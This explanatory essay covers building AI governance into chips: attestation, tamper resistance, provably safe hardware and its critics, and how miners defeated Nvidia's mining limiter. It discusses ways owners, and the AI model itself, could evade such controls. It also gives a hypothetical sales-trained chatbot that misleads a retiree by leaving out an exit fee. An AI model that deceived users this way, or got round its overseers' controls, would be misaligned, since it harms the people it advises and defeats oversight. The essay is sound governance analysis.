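# Objections to Building AI Safety into Chips, and Where Hardware Meets Software

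## What it means to build safety into a chip

Companies train and run large AI models on specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which a few firms design and a handful of factories make. Researchers and lawmakers have proposed using those chips to enforce rules about AI. A chip might count the computation it performs, report where it is, prove to an inspector which software it loaded, or stop working when a licence runs out. Such features are usually called hardware-enabled mechanisms. They are built into an AI chip or attached to it, and they report on, verify or restrict how people use the chip. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), a Washington think tank, preferred the phrase "on-chip governance mechanisms" and imagined export rules that a government could revise with a software update.

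*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts network cards and switches, as well as AI chips, as hardware. It also points out that some mechanisms need no new silicon, only a change to firmware (low-level software, stored on a device, that starts and controls it) or to drivers (software on the host computer that programs use to send work to the chip). A good part of hardware safety is therefore software, and much of the dispute is about who can access that software.

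Chips attract this attention because people can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost but cannot copy a chip. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) adds that big training runs draw enough power for outsiders to notice, that sellers can refuse a buyer, and that computation can be counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Union's AI Act already places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. But developers report this figure themselves, and no jurisdiction Ansari surveyed has an independent technical way to check it.

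### One job, from the model to the wires

Suppose a company fine-tunes a language model (trains an existing model further) on a collection of chemistry papers. The top layer of the stack contains the papers and the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The company can change all of these. This is also the only layer where a person could read the papers and find out whether they concern fertiliser or nerve agents.

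Below the model is a framework, a programming library that turns the training run into a long series of operations on arrays of numbers and spreads them over many chips. The company can edit the framework too. The size of the model and the number of chips are still easy to see at this level, but the chemistry appears only as arrays of numbers.

The driver comes next. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed how the pieces fit together on Nvidia's H100, the GPU that much of this literature uses as its example. One part of the driver runs beside the user's program, and another, whose source code Nvidia publishes, runs in the core of the operating system. The host machine's administrator controls both parts and, in the GPU's ordinary mode, can also read and alter the GPU's control registers and memory. A stream of memory copies and requests to run small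 programs passes through the driver.

Control begins to pass from the operator to Nvidia at the firmware. Nvidia bundles the H100's firmware with its driver releases, so the operator installs it, but a security processor on the GPU checks for Nvidia's signature before starting it. Unless someone bypasses the check, the operator can load only Nvidia's firmware. This firmware handles start-up and allocates the GPU's resources, but it has no more information about a job's purpose than the driver does.

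Nvidia burns a unique key into fuses in the silicon during manufacture, and software cannot rewrite it later. The H100 also has counters for FLOP, instructions, memory accesses, power and traffic on its connections. Ansari considers these counters the cheapest basis for metering but the weakest against a determined owner, because Nvidia designed them for debugging and they can be reached through firmware interfaces. For the chemistry job, they would record about the same large number of multiplications for either sort of chemistry.

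The last part is the links, which include fast connections between neighbouring GPUs, a slower one to the host processor, and network cards and switches that connect to the rest of the cluster. The data-centre operator can rewire them. According to O'Gara and colleagues, a host processor can list its own connections but may lack a map of the cluster, and a switch receives information only about the devices plugged into it. It is hard to establish from these devices even how many chips are working on one job. Nvidia's management software has information about the wider cluster, but the operator decides whether to run it, and the same researchers doubt that a regulator could rely on it without leaving easy ways to get around the rules.

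The layers closer to the hardware have less information about what a job is for, though they are mostly harder for the owner to tamper with. Engineers use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between the operations a chip can observe and the purpose of the program. Supporters of hardware controls concede that this gap exists. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a design for governing AI agents, uses evidence from hardware about which model ran and how much computation it used, and leaves the question of harm to a separate adjudication. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) similarly assigns verification of the computing to hardware and safeguards on the model's behaviour to software.

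### Trust, start-up and tampering

Every check of this kind depends on a starting point that is not itself checked. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and colleagues, 2022), a report from the US standards agency NIST, calls this a root of trust and describes it as "implicitly trusted". The H100's fused key and fixed start-up code are an example. The report recommends keeping the root as small as possible. It also notes that an attacker can overwrite a root that consists only of firmware, while a root fixed in hardware is much harder to change, so its maker may be unable to repair a flaw in it.

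Secure boot extends that trust to the start-up software. The device checks the signature on each piece of this software before running it, and refuses to run anything that fails. For example, a laptop with secure boot will not start from a system loader that someone has altered. The signature establishes who issued the code and that nobody has changed it since, but the code may still contain mistakes.

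Remote attestation sends the result to someone elsewhere. The device sends a signed report of its hardware and the software it loaded. The report identifies each piece of software by a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the software does. A hospital that rents a GPU in another firm's data centre might demand such a report before uploading patient records. A basic report covers the platform, so it would be the same for the hospital and the chemistry company if both used the same approved firmware.

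All of this depends on nobody tampering with the hardware. O'Gara and colleagues call a device tamper-proof if no relevant attacker has the ability and budget to interfere with it. A bank vault may therefore be tamper-proof against a burglar with one evening but not against an army with a month. A tamper-evident device does not stop interference but lets an inspector notice it quickly and cheaply, as the foil seal on a medicine bottle does. A tamper-responsive device reacts to interference. For example, some commercial security modules, the hardened boxes in which companies keep cryptographic keys, erase those keys when they detect an intrusion. Most existing work concerns smart cards and other small devices that produce little heat. An AI chip draws hundreds of watts, so a sealed enclosure around it has to release that heat while still keeping probes out.

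### Three jobs and twenty mechanisms

Ansari, an engineer at the University of Chester, complains that policy papers discuss all these proposals as though they were equally ready. The taxonomy sorts 20 mechanisms by the job each would do. Monitoring means finding out what people use computation for. Verification means confirming a claim about that use, ideally without exposing the developer's secrets. Enforcement means preventing or penalising a breach. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes an enforcement mechanism, an off-switch that would put thousands of small security blocks in each chip.

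Ansari then grades each mechanism on a four-point scale based on technology readiness levels, engineers' nine-step measure of how close an invention is to use. "Currently deployable" (levels 7 to 9) means a working prototype or product exists. "Near-term" (4 to 6) means the mechanism needs engineering but no fundamental research. "Requires R&D" (2 and 3) means it is plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" (1) means it is an idea with no clear way to build it. Several mechanisms appear twice because they have an easy version and a hard version that differ in readiness.

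| Readiness | Monitoring | Verification | Enforcement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Currently deployable | Cloud billing records; workload classification with cooperative customers; power monitoring; analysis of trade data | Physical inspection | Cloud providers refusing service; export controls; licensing through reports |
| Near-term | Workload classification that withstands evasion; identity checks on cloud customers; location tracking in software; chip registries | Remote attestation on existing commercial features | Limits on networking outside the chip; controls on chipmaking equipment |
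| Requires R&D | Counting FLOP on the chip | Attestation of whole workloads; proof of training; claims from a FlexHEG guarantee processor; attestation that withstands a state | Off-switches in the chip; remote disablement; licences that the chip enforces |
| Speculative | None | Training runs that start only when several parties sign | Limits on networking inside the chip; remote disablement, as a political matter |

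The eight entries in the top row, such as billing records, electricity meters, customs data and inspectors, require no new features in a chip. Nearly everything a newcomer would picture on hearing "safety built into a chip" is in the third row.

Ansari compares how ready each mechanism is with how much it is needed in four settings: regulation inside one country, agreements between two states, a multilateral treaty with an inspection body, and self-regulation by industry. The main finding is that, apart from physical inspection and supply-chain controls, the mechanisms treaties need most are the least mature. Domestic regulation can largely work with existing mechanisms. A treaty between rivals would rely on six: counting FLOP on the chip, proof of training (a protocol that lets an inspector replay samples of a training run), FlexHEG claims, off-switches, physical inspection and supply-chain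 controls. The first four all require R&D.

The long lead time makes this worse. Ansari adopts an earlier estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and that new chips would take another four years to spread, and puts the total at six to eight years or longer. Governments can demand new features in chips only while a few companies control advanced manufacturing. Better methods of distributed training have already weakened that leverage, which Ansari expects to erode by about 2032 under pessimistic assumptions and to last until about 2036 under optimistic ones. If work began in 2026, the new chips would be in wide use sometime between those dates.

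The grades deserve some caution because they are one engineer's reading of published work, made without a panel of experts, and chipmakers may privately be further along. A larger limitation for safety is that the scale measures only whether engineers can build something. A FLOP counter could rise from level 2 to level 9 without recording anything about whether the resulting model is dangerous.

### When the owner is the attacker

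A threat model describes who the attacker is, what they can reach and what they can spend. Ansari distinguishes three tiers of attacker. Commercial firms want to escape a licence fee or a reporting duty, and would mostly look for weaknesses in software and firmware. Existing techniques such as signed firmware can in principle counter these attacks. Well-funded groups outside government, working in permissive jurisdictions, could also attack selected chips physically. States have specialised laboratories and can take a chip apart, though doing so to thousands of chips one at a time is uneconomic even for them. The bigger danger is that a state could introduce a hidden weakness during design or manufacturing, which would affect a whole production run.

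Ansari concludes that protection need not be perfect, but that it should cost firms and private groups more to defeat than to comply with, and should leave traces when a state interferes. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors look for signs of diversion but cannot physically prevent it. This standard seems right for a state that wants to cheat and stay in the treaty. It helps much less against a state that no longer minds being caught, which O'Gara and colleagues treat separately as an "openly adversarial" context. Tamper evidence is also useful only if someone inspects the chips, and *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a supporter's overview, accepts that the approach fails if rivals will not admit each other's inspectors to their data centres.

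In ordinary computer security, the owner of a machine helps defend it by installing patches, reporting break-ins and locking the door. A hardware-enabled mechanism may have to work against the owner, who has physical access to the chip, unlimited time and a reason to disable the mechanism.

Confidential computing is the commercial technology closest to what the proposals need, but it meets only part of that need. It uses a trusted execution environment, a region of a processor meant to protect code and data even from the machine's operator. Nvidia's threat model allows for a hostile operator who may control the host's operating system and even replace the GPU's firmware. According to Gu and colleagues, it excludes sophisticated physical attacks on the chip. It also excludes availability, since whoever controls the host can always deny service. These exclusions matter little to a hospital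 renting a GPU from a reputable cloud company, but they matter if the cloud company and its customer would each prefer that the regulator learn nothing. An owner who cannot forge a report can still fail to send one, so the rules have to cover missing reports.

Rohlf (2024), an engineer's critique of early proposals, compares building safety into chips to digital rights management, the locks publishers put on films and games that customers have in their possession. Rohlf's main concern is how the cost of an attack grows with the number of chips. If breaking each chip takes fresh laboratory work, breaking a thousand costs about a thousand times as much as breaking one. If the chips share a software flaw, an attack thatworked on one can be repeated on the rest at little extra cost, and the people who would have to install the fix are the ones exploiting the flaw. Rohlf grants that the protected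 processor in Apple's iPhone has largely held up in recent years, but expects an adversary facing export controls to spend far more than anyone spends on unlocking a phone.

Ansari's tiers leave out one attacker, the AI model running on the chip. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) objects that earlier proposals guard against people who should not have the chip and ignore the possibility that the model itself is the threat. A model with access to its host machine would start its attack inside that machine, at the software layers the owner controls.

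### Who objects, and what they want

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, doubt how much these mechanisms can do to make AI safe. A chip can enforce a rule only if someone has written it in terms the chip can check, and nobody has solved the specification problem of writing a rule that captures what people mean by "safe". These researchers are concerned with how models behave, and even a perfectly enforced licence for a training run doesn't determine what the trained model will do.

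Hardware-security engineers tend to set that question aside and ask whether the mechanism would withstand attacks by the chip's owner. Many of them are also the people who would build it. The report by O'Gara and colleagues, which grew out of a workshop that included hardware-security researchers, lists attacks and open research questions for each mechanism. Because these lists are a research agenda as well as a warning, they do not amount to opposition.

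Chipmakers sell many of their products abroad, to buyers who may not want a chip that a foreign government can switch off. Nvidia's position, as its security chief, David Reber Jr., wrote in August 2025 in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, is that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". But chipmakers might also gain a larger market if chips reported reliably, because governments might then loosen export controls.

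That makes industry's statements about feasibility hard to take at face value. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade body that includes Nvidia, opposed a US bill on tracking chip locations and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Nvidia's representatives had told Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, that of course the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an interview in MIT Technology Review. Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

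## Hardware with mathematically proven limits

Engineers would normally test whether a chip can enforce a rule by building one and letting people attack it. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, of Beneficial AI Research, consider that standard too low, because a cleverer attacker may still break a chip that has survived every attack so far. Their paper *Provably safe systems* (2023) proposed hardware with a mathematical proof that it cannot break its rules. In his December 2023 talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark explained that by "provable" he meant "the harm being impossible according to the laws of physics" rather than persuading a judge.

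### From code to chips

The idea comes from proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula proposed in 1998. A program comes with a formal proof that it will satisfy a specification, a precise logical statement of what the program may do. The computer checks the proof and runs the program only if the proof is valid. The original uses were modest, such as ensuring type safety, which stops a program from treating one kind of data as another.

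Tegmark and Omohundro define provably compliant hardware as a device that operates under a "provable contract", a formal rule that secure circuitry checks before the device acts. A GPU of this kind would run only code that carries a proof of meeting the GPU's specification. They argue that running an unapproved program on the chip would be as physically impossible as a perpetual motion machine. They would put similar contracts on DNA synthesisers, military drones and chip factories. Their list starts with nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, followed by the GPUs that run advanced AI.

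Producing a program for such a chip takes four steps: discovering the algorithm, writing the specification, writing code that meets it, and proving that the code does so. Tegmark and Omohundro want humans to keep control of the specification, with help from AI. In 2023 they thought the hard parts were writing the code and proving it correct. People had done both for seL4, a small operating-system core, but only with "gargantuan effort". They also expected that most programs people eventually deployed would not be neural networks, which seemed too messy to verify. Instead, AI would extract what a network had learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. Until somebody manages that, a chip that runs only programs with a full proof of behaviour would not run today's language models, all of which are neural networks.

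Limits on place and time require much less, because a chip can enforce them without anyone understanding the program. For a geofence, the chip would contain a location module and a list of places where it may run. Engineers could then prove mathematically that the circuit stops the chip from running whenever the module reports a position outside the permitted area. To conclude that the chip will not run in a forbidden country, they would also have to show that the reported position is close to the real one and that nobody can bypass the module.

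Expiry works in much the same way. A program has an end date, the chip has a clock, and the theorem covers the comparison between them. The proof is useful only if the clock is accurate and nobody can set it back.

Key erasure is meant to stop the owner from interfering with any of this. Sensors would measure temperature, pressure, radiation, electric and magnetic fields, and similar conditions, and a contract would define which readings count as an attack. If the chip detected an attack, it would delete its cryptographic keys and could no longer decrypt its data or prove its identity. Tegmark and Omohundro want a proof that the sensors catch every physically possible attack. They also warn that someone could trigger the erasure deliberately to disable the hardware.

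The theorems in these examples cover the logic of the chip, and each needs a further argument connecting it to the physical parts. Tegmark and Omohundro list making this connection among their unsolved "challenge problems". They write that engineers can treat any physical device approximately as a computation, but someone has to bound the errors in the approximation.

### Why insist on a proof?

Their case for going to all this trouble has six steps:

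1. If a system has no proof of safety, there is some way to make it unsafe.
2. A sufficiently capable AI may find that way, and will use it if the AI or the person controlling it is malicious.
3. People therefore need infrastructure for which a safety proof exists.
4. They need to have the proof in hand, because an adversary can manufacture evidence and manipulate beliefs but cannot prove a falsehood.
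5. Proofs are hard to find and easy to check, so people can let an untrusted AI do the finding and trust only the checker.
6. Chips that refuse to run code without a proof turn the result into a physical barrier.

The claim about checking is the best supported of these. A checker for Metamath, a large library of formal mathematics, takes only about 300 lines of Python. It gives the same result whether a mathematician or a hostile AI wrote the proof.

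The opening claim, which Tegmark and Omohundro derive from Gödel's completeness theorem, needs more care. Under this theorem, any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms, where a model is any structure that the axioms describe correctly. So if a safety property has no proof, some structure fits the axioms and violates the property. This is a strong result for a computer with a finite number of states and an exact description, because checking every state would in principle produce either a violation or a proof.

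The axioms describe a chip on paper. If the description leaves something out, the lack of a proof may mean only that the description is too incomplete. More worryingly, even when the proof is valid, an attacker can get into the real chip through something the description omitted.

### Proofs concern symbols

Andrew Dickson based a 2024 critique on this gap. He criticized both Tegmark and Omohundro's paper and the broader framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which Tegmark and Omohundro also co-wrote. In this framework, a world model describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Nora Ammann, another co-author of that paper, quoted and answered Dickson at length in *In response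 to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025).

Dickson's central objection is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, whereas people deploy machines in the world. For example, engineers formally verified the onboard software of the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars, which guaranteed that the software would not fail because of its own bugs. The guarantee did not cover the physical process of landing, or even a short circuit or defective transistor in the lander's computer.

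Chips have had the same trouble. In the discussion under a list of research projects, *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024), Omohundro notes that chipmakers have long supported formal methods because mistakes in silicon are so expensive, but have mostly used them on digital logic. Most memory chips have a weakness called Rowhammer, in which activity in one row of cells can change bits stored in the next. A proof about digital logic assumes that a bit changes only when a program writes to it, so the memory can still change even when the logic is flawless.

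Omohundro concludes that the model should extend down to the electromagnetism and materials of the memory chip. That would deal with Rowhammer, but engineers still would not know what else they had left out.

A better reply, from Ammann, is that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, it might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, without predicting the actual value. Ammann calls this a sound over-approximation, meaning that the model allows for everything that could really happen, along with some things that could not.

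For example, suppose engineers assume only that a chip's expiry clock is within ten minutes of the true time. If the chip must never run after midnight, they can make it stop when its clock reads 23:50. It will then stop somewhere between 23:40 and midnight, and the proof holds for every clock error in the assumed range. The chip loses up to twenty minutes of use, which hardly anyone would mind.

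The proof does not establish the ten minutes, however. That figure depends on a physical clock controlled by an owner who may want it to run slow. Measuring how far such clocks drift in an ordinary data centre would not show what a determined owner could do to one. Omohundro makes a similar point about steel beams. An engineer's model of their strength is sound until an adversary tampers with the manufacturing. The formal model then has to include weaknesses in its own assumptions.

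Ammann would also have a monitor compare the running system with the model's predictions and switch to a more cautious mode if they diverge. A commenter on Ammann's essay liked the monitor but thought it "would be entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". This is a little unfair, because a guarantee that depends on a model is still worth having, and the monitor can detect signs that the model has failed. But such a guarantee is weaker than physical impossibility. Ammann accepts this and says that the approach does not promise "100% safety". Ammann's example of a useful result is a proof that some component has at most a 1% chance of overheating.

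### Is this the machine in the proof?

Dickson asks how anyone could know that "the machine described by the proof is this machine", even if the model is complete and the proof is correct. An inspector facing a rack of sealed GPUs would need to establish that the wires and transistors match the design, that the factory introduced no defects, and that nobody added a backdoor along the way.

Tegmark and Omohundro take the danger seriously. They cite a backdoor made by adding one hidden capacitor, a tiny analogue component, to a chip. A proof about the original design would still be true, but it would offer no protection because the altered chip is a different machine. Their remedies are provably protected manufacturing, a secure record of where each chip has been since it left the factory, and designs that make hidden changes easier to detect. These are sensible, though protected manufacturing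 raises the question of whether the factory's own machines have been altered.

Ammann's answer is to have the chip sign a message with a secret key, which a certificate ties to a particular verified design. This would stop someone from passing off the wrong device with a genuine certificate. But a valid signature shows only that the chip holds the key, and a chip with the extra capacitor can hold it too. Ammann grants that one also has to trust that nobody has tampered with the hardware. The proof therefore depends on a root of trust, as secure boot does, and on whoever installed that root.

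Dickson concludes that any such guarantee would need intensive and continuing physical inspection. Comparing a chip's wiring with its design generally destroys the chip, so inspectors could only check samples. If an attacker had altered 1% of a large batch, inspectors who opened 100 chips at random would miss every altered one about 37% of the time. If they opened 300, they would miss every altered one about 5% of the time. Those odds may be good enough for a regulator, but they are still statistical evidence, which the proof was supposed to replace.

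### Moving the problem around

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the popular Python testing tool Hypothesis, objects to what advocates of formal verification expect from it, not to the method itself. Even a small language model has billions of parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. The three-part framework avoids reasoning about them directly, but Hatfield-Dodds says "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit", because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time on threat modelling, which means asking what people are worried about and why it would or would not happen.

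Omohundro agrees that trying to bound the behaviour of large networks may not be fruitful. He proposes instead requiring the AI to produce a simpler program or plan, with a proof that it meets the safety requirements, before anything is done in a dangerous setting. Another participant in the discussion expected this to be "cripplingly uncompetitive" if applied to every potentially dangerous use.

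Replacing a problem with another can be worthwhile if the new one is easier. With the expiry clock, the question of whether a chip will stop in time became whether its clock is accurate to within ten minutes, which an engineer can at least start to test. Ammann adds that an explicit model lets outsiders read and dispute its assumptions. Replacing the problem helps much less when the world model has to include a person.

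### An obedient chip and a dishonest adviser

Suppose a savings company runs a chatbot on chips with all the limits described so far. The chips work only in Britain, the model expires on 31 December, and the keys are erased if anyone opens the case. A retired teacher asks whether to move a pension into the company's own fund. The company has trained the model to increase sales, and during training, answers that mentioned the fund's exit fee led to lower sales. The model replies that the fund has grown by 9% in each of the past three years and that many retired people choose it. Both statements are true. The teacher moves the money, believing it will be available at any time, and loses a tenth of it to the exit fee when withdrawing it.

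Throughout the conversation, the chip was in Britain, its expiry date had not passed, its case was shut, and every theorem about it held. An honest answer would have taken about the same amount of computation in the same place, and because of the semantic gap, the chip could not distinguish it from the dishonest one.

The company's regulator might now try to add a rule. A ban on false statements would not have helped, since the model made none. A requirement to disclose everything relevant would have helped, but what is relevant depends on the teacher's plans, and a rule for a chip has to define the word. A rule that the customer must not end up with a false belief comes closest to what people mean by deception. To check it, the verifier would need a model of what the teacher believed before and after reading the answer. It would also have to exclude cases where a customer misreads a clear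 warning.

Dalrymple and colleagues themselves acknowledge this specification problem, that it is hard to write such rules without leaving a large gap between what people specified and what they intended. They also note that without a world model, a verifier can check only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs. This makes the adviser so difficult because many of the rules people care about concern outcomes, and a rule against deception concerns what a person comes to believe.

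No named critic has put this particular case to Tegmark and Omohundro, but a commenter on Ammann's essay raised a similar one, asking how one would write a specification that an AI will not exploit human psychology. Ammann had already acknowledged in the essay that the approach does not seem promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain, and recommended it for systems that science understands well, such as electrical grids and supply chains. The two sides therefore have similar views on the adviser.

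### Hardware as a backstop

In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, a short paper from the AAAI/ACM conference on AI, ethics and society, Young (2025) argues that software rules about harm will always have gaps and that physical limits should guard against the harms those rules miss.

Young uses information theory to express the gap. Let O be the truth about whether something is harmful, and let H(O), its entropy, measure in bits how uncertain that is in advance. Let I be the AI's specification. The mutual information I(O; I) measures how much the specification reveals about the truth, and Young's theorem is that for an ambiguous concept it always falls short:

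I(O; I) < H(O)

Suppose half of all cases are harmful and the specification gives the right verdict nine times in ten, with errors equally common in both directions. Then H(O) is 1 bit and I(O; I) is about 0.53 bits. Young proposes the ratio of the two as a measure of alignment. This measure would need supplementing because it treats trivial and fatal mistakes the same.

The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that harm is ambiguous and external to the system. From this, Young concludes that some uncertainty remains after one has consulted the specification. Mutual information equals H(O) minus that remaining uncertainty, so it falls short of H(O) only if some remains. Someone who believed in a perfect rulebook would reject the assumption, which the mathematics does not prove.

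Young also proves that a simplified version of checking one's own interpretation of a set of rules is NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly. Twelve terms with two possible meanings each allow 4,096 readings, and each further term doubles that number. The proof concerns the worst case. It leaves open how hard practical cases are, because engineers have used solvers for problems of the same type to check chip designs since about 2000, as Tegmark and Omohundro mention.

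The proposed backstop would limit a machine's speed, force and reach, whatever its software does. Young compares these limits to a circuit breaker, which trips on current alone. This is convincing for a warehouse robot, because a motor too weak to crush a hand will not do so even if the robot has badly misunderstood its instructions. Young is writing about embodied machines like this and does not discuss AI chips. The nearest equivalents on a chip would be limits on computation, location and time, but the pension adviser could have stayed within tight limits of this kind, because its harm was in a couple of sentences.

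### A narrower claim

One commenter on Dickson's critique thought it attacked a much broader claim than the proposals made. Dickson had argued that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating entire human bodies for years. The commenter replied that the proposals concerned narrower questions, such as whether a synthesiser can make certain known pathogens, and that the examples included AI hardware with a provable geofence or time limit. A geofence only has to stop a chip from working in the wrong place, and proving that it does so would not require a model of the human body.

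Omohundro similarly replied that formal methods cannot guarantee whatever property someone might want, and that engineers would design new systems to be verifiable rather than try to verify existing ones. For DNA synthesisers, Omohundro imagines a biosafety board listing the permitted sequences. The machine would then prove only that it makes nothing else.

The 2023 paper supports both readings. Its account of how to stop a bioterrorist has data centres refusing to run AI programs "unless they were certified safe" and DNA machines refusing to operate "without a proof of safety", so Dickson did not invent the broad claim. But its closing questions and answers say that provable safety can achieve a lot with properties that are easy to specify, such as keeping intruders out of a computer. *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, an essay defending narrow proofs, argues well that code with no technical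 holes is worth having even though it will not stop a con artist from talking an employee out of a password.

Dickson's complaint that the threats are too complex to model does not apply to the proposal if it is read narrowly. The objections about symbols and about the machine in the rack still apply to a geofenced chip, though a location module is a much smaller thing to model and inspect than a society. The narrow version also would not control what software the chip runs. A proven geofence works as an export control, but the pension adviser could still run on the chip.

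### Did AI help come too late?

Advocates of proof expected AI to do most of the work of making AI safe. Dickson predicted that AI would provide major help with the whole job only once it was superintelligent, if at all, which would be too late. Dickson granted that AI would probably help with proving theorems, but expected trouble in the earlier steps of modelling and specification.

Theorem proving has since advanced quickly. Goldhaber and Omohundro reported in 2024 that many researchers expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD in about two years. Ammann pointed to language models that learn from the results of a proof-checking program. Their success rate on miniF2F, a set of formal mathematics problems, rose from 26% to 63% within a year. The AI writes the proof and a program checks it, as Tegmark and Omohundro envisioned.

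Even a perfect score would not answer Dickson's point about modelling. The definitions in a pure mathematics problem describe its objects completely, so nobody has to measure anything to check whether they left something out. A theorem that an encryption scheme is secure covers attacks on the mathematics, but not a chip that runs the scheme correctly and leaks the key through its power consumption.

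AI may still help with part of the modelling. Ammann expects AI assistants to draft formal models and look for counterexamples, and a system that writes good formal proofs should be able to turn an engineering textbook into formal statements. But much of the work of discovering what the textbook omits about a particular chip happens in a laboratory.

A proof about a physical object would be a better test. Goldhaber and Omohundro's project list includes a good candidate, a mechanical lock that provably nobody can pick. Such a lock would have few parts and no software, but people immediately disagreed about what counts as picking, and whether a key-shaped device with adjustable teeth and pressure sensors would qualify. Omohundro answered that any security claim is relative to a stated class of attackers.

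Hatfield-Dodds called the lock "a beautifully compact crux" and offered to bet up to $10,000, at odds of up to ten to one, that nobody would attempt it or that the attempt would fail. Someone who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* took the other side, with an original deadline of the end of 2026. That person later put the chance of success below 10%, because they had expected at least one relevant project to start within six months and had seen none. They added that AI might still speed things up. The low estimate is better evidence of how few people are working on physical proofs than of how hard the proofs are. A GPU is a harder case than the lock because it has billions of transistors and its owner can attack it in many more ways.

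## Chips that try to recognise a forbidden workload

A chip can enforce a geofence whatever program it is running. But many proposed rules concern the program itself, such as a ban on unregistered training runs or on helping people make nerve agents. To enforce such a rule, the chip or its driver would have to recognise the forbidden job from its operations. A program's purpose is hard to infer from its operations, a problem known as the semantic gap.

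Most of the work in a large AI model is matrix multiplication. Here a chip multiplies a grid of four numbers (2 and 1 in the top row, 0 and 3 in the bottom row) by a column of two (4 and 5):

2 × 4 + 1 × 5 = 13

0 × 4 + 3 × 5 = 15

During inference, when a language model is answering a question, the grid holds some of the model's weights and the column stands for a word in the question. During training, the model does the same calculation, and a later one adjusts the grid. In a weather model, the column might hold the temperature and humidity of a patch of air, and the grid a rule for estimating both a few minutes later. If the word in the question is "phosphorus", the chip gets 13 and 15 whether the person asking wants to feed tomatoes or make a nerve agent.

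A long series of multiplications reveals more about a workload than a single one. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) divides a training step into a forward pass, which computes the model's output; a backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change; and an optimiser update, which changes the weights. Inference has only the forward pass. Training and inference therefore leave different traces over time, and a classifier might learn to tell them apart. A harmful answer and a harmless answer of the same length both consist of forward passes, so this method would not distinguish them.

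### Nvidia's mining limiter

Nvidia has already sold a product meant to recognise one kind of job and slow it down. In early 2021, people were buying up scarce gaming GPUs to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Mining meant running one public algorithm repeatedly, at a speed called the hash rate. In February, Nvidia announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* that the drivers for its new RTX 3060 card would detect "specific attributes" of this algorithm and cut the hash rate by about half.

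Recognising the mining algorithm was easier than stopping miners from removing the limiter. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* objected that miners would only have to alter one driver to remove the limit from every card. Nvidia spokesperson Brian Del Rizzo replied that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the firmware and the chip prevented this, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia: RTX 3060 vBIOS Prevents Removal of Hash Rate Limiter*.

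Less than a month after the launch, Nvidia itself released a driver for developers that lacked part of the limiter. The company said the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development". The cards accepted the driver because it carried Nvidia's genuine signature, as Smith (2021) explained in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*. Nvidia could not recall the driver because it had no expiry date and people had already copied it. The damage was limited because the driver was for Windows, while industrial miners preferred Linux, and because some of the driver's other checks for mining still worked.

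Nvidia then changed its new RTX 3060s so that those shipped from mid-May 2021 would not run the faulty driver, though cards already in use still could. Nvidia did not explain how the change worked, but Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*, made an educated guess that fuses in the chip would block older firmware, the firmware would block older drivers, and the driver would help to detect mining and slow it. In *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*, Nvidia's Matt Wuebbling announced that the company was also extending the limiter to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards.

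Other companies' mining software gradually defeated these versions too. One program got limited cards to about 70% of full speed. In May 2022 the mining company NiceHash announced that its software could remove the limit entirely on some cards, according to The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022). PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* relayed a test in which an RTX 3080 Ti reached full speed, though the software didn't work for some owners of other cards. Ethereum ended GPU mining that September. About a month later Nvidia seems to have dropped the limiter without announcing it. In *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022), PC Gamer tested a new driver and found that the hash rate on a closely related currency rose from 75 million to over 103 million hashes a second.

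In the first failure, the signature check worked, but Nvidia had signed a faulty driver. A regulator using a similar limiter for AI would depend on the chipmaker's release process and on the chipmaker continuing to want the limiter.

A supporter of AI chip controls could fairly answer that a gaming card is a poor test, although no named proponent seems to have done so. Miners unlocked cards that Nvidia had already sold, so Nvidia had less reason to invest in security than it would under a law with penalties. But the attackers' incentives were weak too. Smith estimated that an unlocked RTX 3060 earned about $5 a day, and a state that wanted a frontier model would spend far more to get past a limiter. Stronger hardware also would not have stopped Nvidia from signing the wrong driver.

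### Recognising AI training

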